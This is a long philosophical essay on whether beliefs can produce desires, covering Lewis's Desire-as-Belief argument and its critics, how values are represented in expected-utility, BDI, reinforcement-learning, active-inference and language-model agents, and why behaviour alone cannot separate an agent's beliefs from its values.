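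According to Holton, Smith is left with an appeal to simplicity. Ordinary beliefs and desires explain everything that a combined state would explain, so we need not suppose that combined states exist. This reply is reasonable, but it is much weaker than the original claim that such states are impossible.

### Besires

Philosophers call a state that is both belief-like and desire-like a "besire". Moral judgements are the usual candidates, because they seem both to be about how things are and to motivate people.

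Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that some desires result from recognising reasons. A woman who realises that she will need money when she is old may come to want to save. On Nagel's view, her future need already gives her a reason to save, and she wants to save because she recognises this. A Humean would say that she must already have wanted her future self to be comfortable, or the realisation would not have made her want to save.

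Smith (1989) describes John McDowell and Mark Platts as holding that a cognitive state can be someone's entire motivating reason. In McDowell's version, a kind person who sees that a friend is in trouble does not need an additional desire in order to be moved to help, and someone who is not moved does not see the situation in quite the same way.

*Moral Motivation* uses the example of an airport train to argue against the Humean view that beliefs describe the world without favouring any action. Believing that the train is about to leave does not settle whether to get on it, because you may not want to go to the airport. But believing that going to the airport would be *good* does seem to settle it. If some beliefs already favour one course of action, the Humean view cannot be right about all beliefs.

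Smith's main reply was that people can keep such beliefs and lose the motivation. For example, he claimed that depression can remove any urge to act on what a person thinks matters without changing their view of what matters. If so, the belief and the desire are separate states, even if they reliably occur together in healthy people.

Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, answers that depressed people only *say* they still believe what they believed before, and that studies have found distorted thinking in them as well as reduced motivation. So Smith cannot assume that the belief survives. But distorted thinking about oneself and the future doesn't show that the belief is lost. A depressed man may overestimate his faults and still believe, correctly and confidently, that he ought to ring his mother.

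Even if Smith's direction-of-fit argument shows that beliefs and desires are separate states, rationality could still require them to go together. Smith argued for something like this in *The Moral Problem* (1994). As Holton summarises it, judging an act good means judging that you would want to do it if you were fully rational, and a rational person wants what they judge they would want if they were rational. Looking back on the book, Smith still defends a version of this rationalism. David Lewis used probability theory to attack a version of the idea that rationality requires beliefs and desires to go together.

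### Lewis's argument

The thesis that Lewis set out to refute, in *Desire as Belief* (1988), and *Desire as Belief II* (1996), says that a rational person wants something exactly as much as they believe it to be good. Write Å for the proposition that A is good. If V measures how desirable the person finds something, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P measures how probable they think it is, then for every A:

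$$V(A)=P(\mathring{A})$$

Suppose the council has been discussing whether to close the lake to anglers, and our angler doesn't know whether the lake is now closed. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that closing it would be good, then according to the thesis, his desire for closure has a strength of 0.5.

Lewis also assumed that learning that A is true doesn't change how much a person wants A. This assumption, called invariance, comes naturally from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used. In that theory, the desirability of A is its expected utility, an average over all the detailed ways A could be true, weighted by their probabilities given A. As Williams (2010) shows in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, learning A doesn't change those probabilities, so the average stays the same if the utilities do.

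Now combine the two assumptions. The thesis applies to every rational state of mind, so it holds both before and after the angler learns that the lake is closed. Beforehand, his desire for closure equals P(Å). Afterwards, it equals P(Å | A). Invariance says that the desire has not changed, so:

$$P(\mathring{A}\mid A)=P(\mathring{A})$$

This means that A and Å are probabilistically independent, so learning about the closure doesn't change how likely he thinks it is that closure is good. This independence has to hold for every rational person at every time, but a small piece of news can make it false.

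Suppose the angler at first thinks four cases are equally likely. Then a friend who knows all the facts tells him only that either the lake is closed or closing it would be good. This rules out the last case, in which the lake is open and closing it would not be good, so he now gives each of the other three a probability of one third.

| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, and closure is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
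| Closed, and closure is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Open, and closure would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Open, and closure would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the news, the probability that closure is good was 1/2, and it was also 1/2 given that the lake was closed. After the news, closure is good in two of the three remaining cases, so P(Å) is 2/3. But closure is good in only one of the two cases in which the lake is closed, so P(Å | A) is still 1/2. The thesis now implies that his desire for closure is 2/3 and would fall to 1/2 if he learned that the lake was closed, but Invariance rules out such a fall.

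The same thing happens with other numbers, as long as all four cases start with a probability above zero. Hájek and Pettit point out that the gap between the two probabilities can be large, which also rules out weaker versions of the thesis in which desire only roughly matches belief. Lewis concluded that the thesis is false and that a rational person should keep updating their beliefs in the normal way.

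Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, express the conflict as three claims that cannot all be true. The first is that your desire for something always equals your belief that it is good. The second is that learning that it is true never changes your desire for it. The third is that whether it is true is sometimes correlated with whether it is good. Humeans give up the first claim, and its defenders have tried giving up each of the other two.

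### Giving up invariance

Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, argue that Lewis's assumption is inconsistent with the usual form of Jeffrey's own theory. Jeffrey assigned zero desirability to anything that is bound to be true, since it is never news. On this scale, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be, and people do not welcome news they already have.

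In the pneumonia example, giving the woman penicillin had an expected utility of 0.9 for her sibling. Measured from 0.9, news that she will live is worth 0.1 and news that she will die is worth −0.9. When the sibling becomes certain that she will live, the expected utility rises to 1, so the same news is worth 0. Her survival has become less desirable on this scale, although the sibling cares about her as much as ever.

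Giving up invariance blocks Lewis's proof, but it leaves the thesis with an odd consequence. If a desire always equals a belief about goodness, and the desire moves towards neutral as the outcome becomes certain, then the belief must move with it. On hearing that the sister will survive, the sibling would have to become less sure that her survival is good. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that only the numbers change, while the ranking of outcomes can stay the same. This is a good defence of Jeffrey's scale but a less convincing defence of the thesis, because the number is supposed to be how strongly someone *believes* something.

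Bradley and Stefánsson reject the simple thesis anyway, for a reason that doesn't depend on invariance. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob have fallen out of a boat. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so by the thesis your desire to save her is close to 1. You also think saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving just her. The thesis would then require you to believe with a probability of nearly 2 that saving both is good, but a probability can't exceed 1.

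The simple thesis could avoid this problem only if you were less certain that saving Ann is good. With two friends in the water, your confidence could be no higher than about 1/2, and with six, no higher than about 1/6. Nobody thinks rationality requires this. The problem arises because goodness is all or nothing on this thesis, so the strength of a desire depends entirely on how sure you are that its object is good. A good theory has to allow for degrees of goodness.

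### Keeping facts and values apart

Bradley and List give up the third claim instead. In their model, a possible world has two parts, all the ordinary facts and all the facts about what is good. They assume that a person's beliefs about the two parts are independent. If the person learns only ordinary facts, these beliefs stay independent, and Desire-as-Belief and invariance are both true of the person's desires about those facts.

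The friend's message would not count as an ordinary fact, because it combines information about the lake with information about goodness. Williams also doubts that a person could learn every such combination on its own. Yet people often say such things ("if they haven't closed it, they should").

A bigger problem with this model is that learning facts never changes what the person believes to be good. The research on fish pain could change the angler's view of how much suffering fishing causes, but not his view of how bad suffering is. Bradley and List show how beliefs about *goodness* could fix desires without contradiction, but they do so by assuming that ordinary factual beliefs don't influence beliefs about goodness. Their result therefore doesn't support the hope that accurate beliefs about the world will lead to good values.

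### Letting "good" change its meaning

In Lewis's proof, Å is the same proposition before and after the friend's message. Hájek and Pettit point out that this would not be so if "good" were indexical, like "I" or "here", and its meaning depended partly on the speaker's state of mind. If "closure is good" means "I approve of closure", the friend's message may change the angler's attitudes, and so change which proposition the sentence expresses. The new proposition could have exactly the probability needed to match his desire.

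Lewis anticipated this and wrote that "no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory". The victory is easy because, given enough freedom to choose the proposition, we can nearly always find one with the right probability. Hájek and Pettit reply that the victory still counts, and that several established theories of ethics already treat "good" or "right" in this way. For example, some consequentialists say that the right act is the one the agent expects to do most good, so which act is right changes with the agent's beliefs.

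Indexical theories make disagreement hard to understand. On these theories, the angler is reporting his own disapproval when he says that fishing is bad, and his brother is reporting approval when he says it is fine, so both could be correct. Hájek and Pettit suggest that the brothers might still have something to argue about if they assume that their minds work alike, because a difference between them would then be a sign that one of them has gone wrong.

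The greater problem for the rational reading is that the belief that matches the desire is now partly about the person's own attitudes. Hájek and Pettit acknowledge that this may be consistent with the spirit of Hume's view. They suggest that Hume wanted to separate desires from beliefs about the world outside those desires, and an indexical version keeps that separation.

### Changing the decision theory

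Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that Lewis measured desire wrongly. In Jeffrey's theory, an act's value depends partly on what the act is evidence for, whereas in causal decision theory it depends only on what the act would bring about. In a standard example, a very good predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would not also take a second box, which contains a thousand. Jeffrey's theory favours taking only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory favours taking both, because the money is already in place and the second box adds a thousand in either case.

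If desires follow causal decision theory, learning that A is true can change how desirable A is, so Lewis's argument does not work as stated. Williams shows that it can usually be repaired. Causal and evidential decision theory give the same results for people who know exactly what causes what in their situation, so the contradiction returns for them. These cases count against the thesis because it is meant to hold for all rational agents.

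Williams finds one form of causal decision theory that does escape. It interprets "A is good" as "if A were true, things would be good", and weights outcomes by what would happen if A were true. But on some leading accounts of such statements, it is true that a fair coin tossed a billion times wouldn't land heads every time. Suppose someone offers you two sweets to play a game in which a billion heads would send you to hell, or one sweet not to play. On this theory you should play, because the tiny chance of hell is given no weight. Williams reasonably thinks this is too much to accept for the sake of the thesis. The example of Ann and Bob also counts against any causal version that treats goodness as all or nothing.

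Byrne and Hájek offer Hume's opponents two other replies to Lewis. His result might apply only to impossibly idealised reasoners, or decision theory might be unable to express their view. Either reply would protect the view from Lewis's proof but leave it less exact.

### Campbell's objection

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, accepts invariance and argues that Lewis's proof is unsound for a different reason. Let H be the proposition that something good is the case. It is trivially true that H would be good and that its opposite would not be, so Desire-as-Belief gives H a desirability of 1 and its opposite 0. Averaging over the two, the desirability of things in general is just the probability of H. If the angler learns that the lake is closed, the same reasoning makes the desirability of closure equal to the probability of H given closure. The thesis says that this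 desirability is also P(Å), so:

$$P(\mathring{A})=P(H\mid A)$$

On this account, the probability that closure is good is conditional on the lake being closed. Campbell concludes that Lewis should not have treated A and Å as two separate facts that can combine in four ways. If Campbell is right, the table above describes a state of mind that the thesis rules out.

But Lewis had argued in 1976 that no proposition can have a probability that always matches a conditional probability as beliefs change. If that is right, there is no such proposition as Å, and Campbell has found another way to refute the thesis. Campbell admits that Lewis could reply this way, but says this would be a different argument from the one Lewis gave, and that philosophers dispute the 1976 result.

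### Desire as expected goodness

John Broome's proposal, from 1991, avoids most of these difficulties. It says that a rational person wants something to the extent that they expect the world to be good if it is true. Sort all the possible worlds by how good they are, and let $G_i$ be the proposition that the world is good to degree *i*. Then:

$$V(A)=\sum_i i\,P(G_i\mid A)$$

This allows for degrees of goodness, so it can handle the case of Ann and Bob. It also passes Lewis's test. In the lake case, what matters is how good the world probably is given that the lake is closed, and the friend's message didn't change the probabilities given that the lake is closed.

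Suppose the angler is now 90% sure that fish feel pain, but is unsure whether their pain matters. He gives a probability of 0.4 to its having a weight of 5 and 0.6 to its having no weight. A day's fishing is worth 1 before counting any suffering, so its value is −4 if fish feel pain and their pain matters, and 1 otherwise. The probability of the bad case is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The expected value of fishing is therefore 0.36 × −4 + 0.64 × 1 = −0.8, so he stays at home.

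Now an argument persuades him that animal pain probably doesn't matter, and his 0.4 falls to 0.1. The expected value of fishing rises to 0.55, and he goes back to the lake. He has learned nothing new about fish. A belief about what is good has changed what he wants, and he has broken no rule of probability. (An angler who was certain that the weight was 2 would have stayed at home with the same score of −0.8, so his choice alone wouldn't reveal which of the two he was.)

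The drawback is that we learn very little from the formula about where desires come from. Bradley and Stefánsson show that it restates Jeffrey's own formula, provided we can sort worlds by goodness. Broome himself thought that Humeans and their opponents could both accept it, and would disagree only about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. A Humean can describe our angler as someone who has one basic desire, to do whatever is best, and is very uncertain about how to satisfy it.

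Broome's version also connects desire to beliefs about how good whole worlds are. Williams notes that opponents of Hume usually want to show more than this, for instance that the simple belief that giving this money to charity is good can produce a desire. Broome warned against treating the probability of such a belief as equal to the conditional probabilities in his formula, because of Lewis's 1976 result. Bradley and Stefánsson think the two can be equal if the meaning of the goodness propositions is allowed to shift as the person learns, which brings back a form of indexicality. Allowing this shift also lets them keep the formula when the zero point of desirability moves.

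An agent's beliefs about goodness can consistently determine its desires, provided goodness comes in degrees and what matters is how good things would be if the desire were satisfied. Lewis's result rules out the simpler rule that the desire for A equals the probability of one fixed proposition, "A is good", if invariance holds and the agent can learn things that bear on both.

The angler's brother can follow Broome's formula too. He is certain that the pain of fish has no weight, so he expects fishing to be worth 1 and goes fishing. We can fault him only if we accept a stronger view, which Lewis called Desire by Necessity, that there is one objective good every rational agent desires. The graded version of this view is Broome's formula with the same ranking of worlds for everyone. If a trout's pain lowers a world's place in that ranking, believing that trout feel pain commits the brother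 to wanting to fish less.

Campbell notes that Lewis did not try to refute this version and even called it "comparatively simple and unproblematic". It is consistent, but that doesn't establish which ranking is right. Someone who accuses the brother of irrationality still has to show that the ranking includes the pain of trout and that he must share it to be rational, perhaps by arguing that clear thinking would lead everyone to the same moral truth.

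## Where values sit in different designs of artificial agent

Broome's formula applies to any agent with beliefs about goodness, whatever it is made of. Engineers, however, have to choose which part of a machine holds its preferences, and that choice largely determines what a new belief can change.

We can compare the designs on one small task. Every day an agent in a simulated building goes through one of two doors. The left door leads to a good meal, worth 10, and the right door to a plain meal, worth 4. Then the food behind the left door goes bad, and a bad meal is worth −10.

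### Agents with separate beliefs and desires

An expected-utility agent stores these three numbers in a utility function, separately from its beliefs about the doors. Suppose it hears that the food on the left may have gone bad, and gives this a probability of *p*. The expected utility of the left door is now 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 10 − 20*p*. When *p* is above 0.3, this is less than 4, so the agent goes right. As in the penicillin example, the new belief has changed the agent's choice but not its utility function. Rewriting the utility function would likewise leave the agent's beliefs unchanged.

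The belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture adds a third part, intentions. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that an intention is more than a strong desire, because someone who has formed one usually stops weighing alternatives and starts working out the details. A BDI agent repeatedly updates its beliefs from what it perceives, works out which desires it could pursue, commits to one, and picks a plan from a library that its programmers wrote.

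Suppose such an agent is halfway to the left door when it learns that the food is bad. It still desires a good meal, but whether it turns round depends on how its programmers handled commitment. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, who developed a formal logic for these agents in the 1990s, described several kinds of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded, so ours would carry on to the door. A single-minded agent also gives up when it believes that success is impossible, and an open-minded one can give up because it no longer has the goal. In all of them, a belief can end an intention without affecting the desire behind it.

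Some BDI programming languages also let a new belief create a goal. For example, a programmer can write a rule that makes the agent adopt the goal of telling the cook whenever it comes to believe that some food is bad. If nothing else in the program explains why the agent wants the cook to know, the belief seems to produce a desire on its own, which Humeans deny is possible. They would answer that the rule plays the part of the missing desire. That seems right, since an agent with the same belief but without the rule would not adopt the goal.

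### Learning from reward alone

Reinforcement learning agents learn from reward which actions to take. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes model-based agents, which plan using an internal model of their environment, from model-free agents, which have no such model. A model-free agent can learn from experience how much reward to expect from each action, and then look that number up.

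Q-learning, a standard model-free method, adjusts the estimate for an action each time the agent tries it:

$$Q \leftarrow Q+\eta\,(r+\gamma \max Q'-Q)$$

Here $Q$ is the estimate for the action just taken, $r$ is the reward that followed, and $\max Q'$ is the highest estimate among the actions available in the agent's new situation. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the estimate moves. In the door example, each day ends with the meal, so the agent only compares $r$ with $Q$.

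Our model-free agent starts with estimates of 10 for left and 4 for right, and a learning rate of 0.2. It goes left, eats the bad food and gets −10, which is 20 less than it predicted, so its estimate for left falls by 0.2 × 20, to 6. That is still more than 4, so the next day it goes left again. This time the reward is 16 less than predicted, and the estimate falls by 3.2, to 2.8, so on the third day the agent goes right.

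Telling this agent in advance that the food had gone bad would not have helped, because it stores only a number for each door and has no belief about food to correct. A learner that averages all its past rewards would adapt even more slowly, and its experience would slow it further. It would need 5 bad meals to bring the average below 4 after 10 good meals on the left, and 43 after 100 good meals.

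When our agent stops going left, its estimate is still much too high, at 2.8 instead of −10. It will never correct the estimate, or find out if the cook replaces the food, unless it occasionally tries the left door again. Likewise, in the simulations in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026), agents that settled on one of two equally good routes did not update the values of the other. So what an agent values affects what it later learns. The philosopher Julia Haas argues that human minds also choose what to attend to by assigning value to things, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*.

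### Why a learned value is partly a belief

The 10 for the left door looks like a value because it makes the agent go left, but it is also a prediction of reward, and it can be wrong. Carvalho and colleagues treat such estimates as stored answers to the question of how much future reward to expect. The agent corrects its estimate whenever the reward differs from the prediction, much as a person corrects a belief.

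The number therefore seems to have both directions of fit, because the agent revises it to match the rewards it gets and also acts on it. This makes it a fair candidate for a besire. A Humean could reply that the number moves the agent only because its program picks the action with the highest number. If the program picked the lowest, the same numbers would have sent the agent to the right from the start. On this view, the number is a belief, and the desire for reward lies in the rest of the program.

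But the estimate isn't purely a belief, because it also depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose two agents agree that an action brings nothing at first and a reward of 10 one step later. An agent with a $\gamma$ of 0.9 values the action at 9, and an agent with a $\gamma$ of 0.5 values it at 5. They differ because the first agent is more patient, not because either is mistaken about the world.

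Some agents do not store predictions. A simple policy-gradient learner directly adjusts its probability of going left, raising it when going left turns out well and lowering it when going left turns out badly, without estimating what either door is worth. We can't separate what this agent believes about the left door from how much it wants to go there. A weight on a spring is an extreme case. The spring's force is the only sign within the system that the weight has moved from its resting place, and that force also pulls the weight back.

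### Learning with a world model

A model-based agent stores what each door leads to and what the result is worth. In *Model-based reinforcement learning as cognitive search*, Daw compares this with what psychologists call goal-directed behaviour. A rat whose lever-pressing is goal-directed has to know that pressing produces cheese and that cheese is desirable. When the agent learns that the food behind the left door has gone bad, it changes its estimate for that food from 10 to −10, recalculates the left door's value and chooses the right door the same day, without tasting the food.

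A model-based learner can adjust to changed rewards without a drop in performance only if someone tells it about the change. In the 2026 simulations, model-based learners had to discover the change for themselves, and their performance dropped before it recovered.

Psychologists use a similar test, called outcome devaluation, on animals and people. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the usual procedure with rodents. The animals first learn to press a lever for food. The researchers then make the food unappealing to half of them by letting them eat their fill or conditioning an aversion to it. In the final test, the lever delivers no food, so the animals cannot learn from new results. The animals that no longer want the food press less than the others after moderate training, but just as much after extensive training.

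Many researchers take this as evidence that brains use both kinds of learning. Carvalho and colleagues describe a proposal that the brain relies on whichever system's estimates are less uncertain, which after long training is usually the model-free one. Other researchers explain habits as repeating past actions, with no stored estimate of value.

Even a goal-directed animal may have to find out what an outcome is worth to it. *Animal emotion* describes an experiment by Balleine in which rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for a new food. When some of the rats were later hungry, they pressed no more than those that were not. Rats that had already eaten the food while hungry did press more, in line with its greater value.

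Model-based artificial agents have to estimate how rewarding each outcome is. Their preference for a particular food therefore depends on a belief about reward, which further evidence can correct. Only the aim of getting as much reward as possible stays fixed.

People don't behave exactly like either type of agent. Carvalho and colleagues describe experiments by Momennejad and colleagues (2017) in which participants learned that one starting point led in two steps to $10 and another led to $1. The researchers then swapped either the final rewards or the routes leading to them, showing participants only the later part of each sequence. Either change made the second starting point the better choice. A model-free learner would miss both changes because it would have no new experience of the starting points, while a model-based learner would work out both.

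Participants adjusted to both changes but did better when the rewards had changed than when the routes had, as we would expect if they relied partly on a successor representation, a stored summary of where each starting point leads. Such a summary stays correct when the rewards change, but not when the routes do. An artificial agent that relied on one could adjust immediately to news that the food had gone bad, but not to news that the corridors beyond the doors now led to different kitchens.

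### Preferences written as expectations

Active inference is a theory of the brain that researchers also use to design agents. Instead of a reward function, the agent has a prior, here a probability distribution over the outcomes it might observe, which gives the highest probability to the outcomes it should prefer. The agent then acts to make its observations match this distribution. *Active inference* (2019) gives a formula that turns utilities into such a prior:

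$$P(o)=\frac{e^{U(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{U(o')}}$$

If a good meal has a utility of 2, a plain meal 1 and a bad meal −2, the prior gives them probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%. When the agent is certain what each door leads to and has nothing else to learn, it can score each door by −ln *P*(*o*) and choose the lowest score. A good meal scores 0.33, a plain one 1.33 and a bad one 4.33. Once the agent believes the food on the left is bad, the left door's score rises from 0.33 to 4.33, and the agent goes right.

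The agent's preferences are beliefs only in a formal sense. A person who expected good meals 72% of the time but got bad ones every day would lower the expectation. This agent keeps it and changes doors, so its prior has the direction of fit of a desire. *Active inference* accepts that the contrast with reinforcement learning is in one sense false, because we can interpret a reward function as the logarithm of a prior preference. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) likewise treats specifying the prior as equivalent to designing a reward function.

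The distinction no longer holds if the agent learns its prior from experience, which *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) lists as one way to supply preferences. A simple method is to count how often each outcome occurs. Suppose the counts start at 72 good meals, 27 plain and 1 bad, and the kitchens then serve only bad food for 100 days. Bad meals now make up 101 of the 200 counts, so the agent prefers them to good ones.

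The causal reading is true of this agent, because its experience of the world changes what it wants as an end in itself. But its new preference is absurd even though its record of its meals is accurate, so accurate beliefs can change an agent's terminal values without improving them.

### Reward as evidence about values

People often say that they thought they wanted something until they tried it. John Wentworth and David Lorell take such remarks as evidence that people have beliefs about their own values. They propose that people use reward, meaning the brain's signals of pleasure or disgust, as evidence to revise those beliefs.

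Suppose you try escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoy them. You take this as a sign that they are good. Then someone tells you that they are ant larvae, and your disgust lowers your estimate of how good they are. When you hear that they are healthy, your estimate rises without any new pleasure, because you already believed that health was valuable. Then you realise that you may have an inborn aversion to eating insects. It would cause disgust regardless of what you really valued, so you partly discount the disgust as evidence.

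Suppose, for example, that you give a probability of 1/2 to escamoles going against your values and, independently, 1/2 to your having an inborn aversion. Either one would cause disgust, and nothing else would. Feeling disgust raises the first probability to 2/3, and learning that you have the aversion brings it back to 1/2.

The proposal would help to complete Broome's account of desire, which needs probabilities for different views about what is good but does not explain where they come from. The angler gave a probability of 0.4 to the view that the pain of fish matters. If he flinches whenever he removes a hook, Wentworth and Lorell would count the flinch as evidence for that view, unless he could attribute it to squeamishness.

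Critics have asked what these beliefs are about. They argue that learning implies there is a fact to learn, whereas a person's desires may shift over time without approaching any settled set of values. Wentworth and Lorell reply that people reason *as if* they had values to discover, which leaves open whether they really do. Another objection is that people talk about their values changing. A man who says he used to care about football isn't admitting that he was mistaken about what he valued. The proposal can allow for this if his rewards consistently indicated that he valued football when he was young and something else later.

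A more serious objection is that evidence may never settle which signals to trust. Suppose someone loves singing but finds it meaningless when ill. Illness may distort the signal, or they may value singing only when healthy. Defenders of the proposal reply that good scientific models also contain quantities that no amount of data fixes exactly. Even someone who knew the speed of every particle in a gas would be slightly unsure of its temperature. But that uncertainty shrinks as the number of particles grows, whereas more experiences of meaningless singing while ill would fit both explanations equally well, so the singer has to choose between them on other grounds.

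### Values built from learned concepts

Beren Millidge has proposed an account of how the brain forms values, though he calls it speculative and expects many of the details to be wrong. He thinks human values are mainly concepts people pick up from their culture as they learn to predict what others say and do. For example, a child hears adults call things fair or unfair and learns to predict their verdicts. At this stage, the child only knows about fairness. The child starts to value it when the brain's reward system associates it with reward, perhaps because sharing brings praise. The child can then make plans by thinking about what would be fair, and can come to find fairness rewarding in itself.

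On this account, a new belief can change what someone values because these charges spread between closely related concepts. Suppose the angler is horrified by the idea of hurting a dog but has always seen fish as little different from vegetables. Reading about pain in fish brings his concept of a fish closer to his concept of a dog, and some of his horror at hurting dogs spreads to hurting fish. He has gained a new concern without reasoning his way to it from an old one. Repetition alone can also bring concepts together, and Millidge thinks most propaganda works this way. His account therefore supports the causal reading much better than the rational one.

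Steven Byrnes, a researcher who gives inborn drives a larger role in human motivation, doubts that language is so important. People can easily value what a word means in one sense but not in another, and he considers the wish to impress friends as basic a drive as hunger. Millidge replied that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts more generally. Another critic argued that reward also steers what people learn about the world, which would mean that values and concepts shape each other.

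### Language models

The same set of weights holds everything a language model has learned about food and about how to treat people. The model has no separate utility function or table of estimates that developers could inspect. Developers may have used a second model to rate its answers during post-training, but the finished model can run without it.

If a user tells a capable language model that the food behind the left door has gone bad, the model will normally recommend the right door. In this respect it behaves like an agent with a world model, although nobody built a separate planner into it. The new information is in the conversation and doesn't change the model's weights, so without some added memory its effect ends with the conversation.

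Developers can also change what a model believes by training it further. This alters weights that may also affect how the model evaluates things. Researchers cannot tell from the design alone whether the model's values will change along with the belief, so they have to measure both.

Millidge's account suggests that a model trained on human writing should acquire human concepts of value, because they help it predict what people write. He is much less sure that training with reward can reliably make a model pursue those concepts.

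### Which designs resemble the human chain

In expected-utility agents, ordinary BDI agents and model-based learners, beliefs affect only instrumental values. New information can change which action they prefer, such as which door to open, but not their basic aims. The same is true of active inference agents with a fixed prior belief, although they are described in different notation.

Model-free learners only partly separate beliefs from values, because each estimate they learn is partly a prediction and partly a preference. Simple policy-gradient learners don't separate them at all, and neither does an active inference agent that learns to prefer whatever it usually gets.

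Agents that learn what to value through the same concepts they use to understand the world are the best candidates for something like the whole chain. Wentworth and Lorell's proposal and Millidge's account both describe people this way, and language models may be the nearest thing engineers have built. But we could not tell which of these designs an agent has just by watching it go through the right-hand door, since many combinations of beliefs and values would produce the same choice.

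## What behaviour can reveal about values when beliefs are unknown

Ruth and Tom both take an umbrella to work. Ruth thinks the probability of rain is 0.3. She rates the nuisance of a soaking at 10 and of carrying the umbrella at 2 in any weather. Tom thinks rain is more likely, at about 0.46, but everything that happens in the rain bothers him half as much as it bothers Ruth.

| | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
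| Probability of rain | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Cost of going without, if it rains | 10 | 5 |
| Cost of going without, if it stays dry | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of carrying, if it rains | 2 | 1 |
| Cost of carrying, if it stays dry | 2 | 2 |
| Expected cost of going without | 3 | 2.31 |
| Expected cost of carrying | 2 | 1.54 |

Ruth and Tom have different beliefs and different values, but they act the same way. This match is not a coincidence of the numbers, and anyone who can observe only behaviour will keep finding pairs like them.

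### Exchanging probability for utility

Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, gives a general recipe for making such pairs. An agent has a probability $P(w)$ for each way the world might be, and $r(a,w)$ is the outcome of doing $a$ in world $w$. The agent maximises expected utility, which in this notation is

$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(r(a,w))$$

Now choose any feature of the world, such as rain, and let $[e(w)]$ be 1 in worlds that have it and 0 in worlds that don't. Double the weight of the worlds with the feature, then divide by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. Finally, halve all the utilities in those same worlds:

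$$P'(w)=\frac{P(w)\,(1+[e(w)])}{Z},\qquad U'(o,w)=\frac{U(o)}{1+[e(w)]}$$

When we multiply the new probability by the new utility, the doubling and the halving cancel:

$$\sum_w P'(w)\,U'(r(a,w),w)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_w P(w)\,U(r(a,w))$$

Every act's score shrinks by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. For Ruth, $Z$ = 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.3, and Tom's expected costs are hers divided by 1.3.

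Any positive factor would work in place of 2. If we multiply the weight of rain by 231 and divide the badness of each outcome in rain by 231, we get a third commuter who is 99% sure of rain, hardly minds a soaking and still takes the umbrella. So Ruth's choices are compatible with any probability of rain above 0 and below 1.

Giving Ruth and Tom new information doesn't reveal their values either. Suppose the barometer rises, and both agree that this is twice as likely before a dry day as before a wet one. Ruth's probability of rain drops to 0.18 and Tom's to 0.3. Going without an umbrella now has a lower expected loss than carrying one for both Ruth (1.76 against 2) and Tom (1.5 against 1.7), so both leave their umbrellas at home. Their values still differ, because Ruth would have carried hers at a probability of 0.3, but we can't tell this from their behaviour without knowing Tom's probability.

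Taylor also describes a limiting case, in which we credit every agent with the same desire, to maximise some quantity *U*, and explain all their differences by what they believe about *U*. On this description, Ruth believes that a soaking lowers *U* by 10, and Tom believes that it lowers *U* by 5. This is close to the Humean's description of the angler as having one basic desire, to do whatever is best. Choices alone therefore can't establish that someone's beliefs have changed their values, because we could always say that only their beliefs changed.

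Taylor uses the exchange in a wider case against the orthogonality thesis and considers it one of the weaker arguments. But as a point about what we can learn from behaviour, it follows from algebra, and I see no way around it except to restrict the form utilities can take.

### What it buys to hold utilities fixed

The recipe works only if utilities can depend on the state of the world. Carrying an umbrella lowers Tom's utility by 1 on a wet day and by 2 on a dry one. If we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state, we rule out utilities like Tom's, and we can then infer people's probabilities from their bets.

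For example, suppose we offer Ruth a choice between £1 if it rains and £1 if she draws a red card from a pack. If she is indifferent when 30% of the cards are red, and we assume that £1 is worth the same to her in any weather, we correctly conclude that she gives rain a probability of 0.3. Tom is also indifferent at 30%, but he thinks rain is more likely than that and values £1 half as much on a wet day as on a dry one. If we made the same assumption about him, we would underestimate the probability he gives to rain.

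It is usually harmless to assume that someone betting on drizzle values money equally whether or not it drizzles. The same kind of assumption is a bad one for a man who turns down a bet that pays only if he dies tomorrow, since he may think his death is unlikely or may just have no use for the winnings.

Leonard Savage's version of decision theory makes this assumption by attaching probabilities to states and utilities to consequences. *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* points out that this does little harm as long as the consequences include everything the agent cares about. For Tom, that would mean counting "a pound on a wet day" as a separate consequence. But Savage's proof that choices fix a unique probability needs an act for every way of pairing states with consequences, including an impossible one that gives Tom a pound on a wet day when the day is dry.

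Richard Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis used against Desire-as-Belief, has no such division. As a result, even a complete ranking of propositions can fit different combinations of probabilities and desirabilities.

Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, argues that the problem is worse than this. He starts from David Lewis's project of working out what a man called Karl believes and wants from the physical facts about him. Three possible worlds could agree on everything Karl will ever see or do, and differ only in, say, what happens after his death. One interpretation gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and values of 3, 6 and 9. Another gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0 and values of 7, 7 and 5. In both, the three worlds have a total probability of 0.6 and a probability-weighted average value of 7, so both interpretations predict the same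 behaviour whatever Karl learns. Yet in the first, Karl thinks the third world is the most likely and the best of the three, while in the second he rules it out and likes it least.

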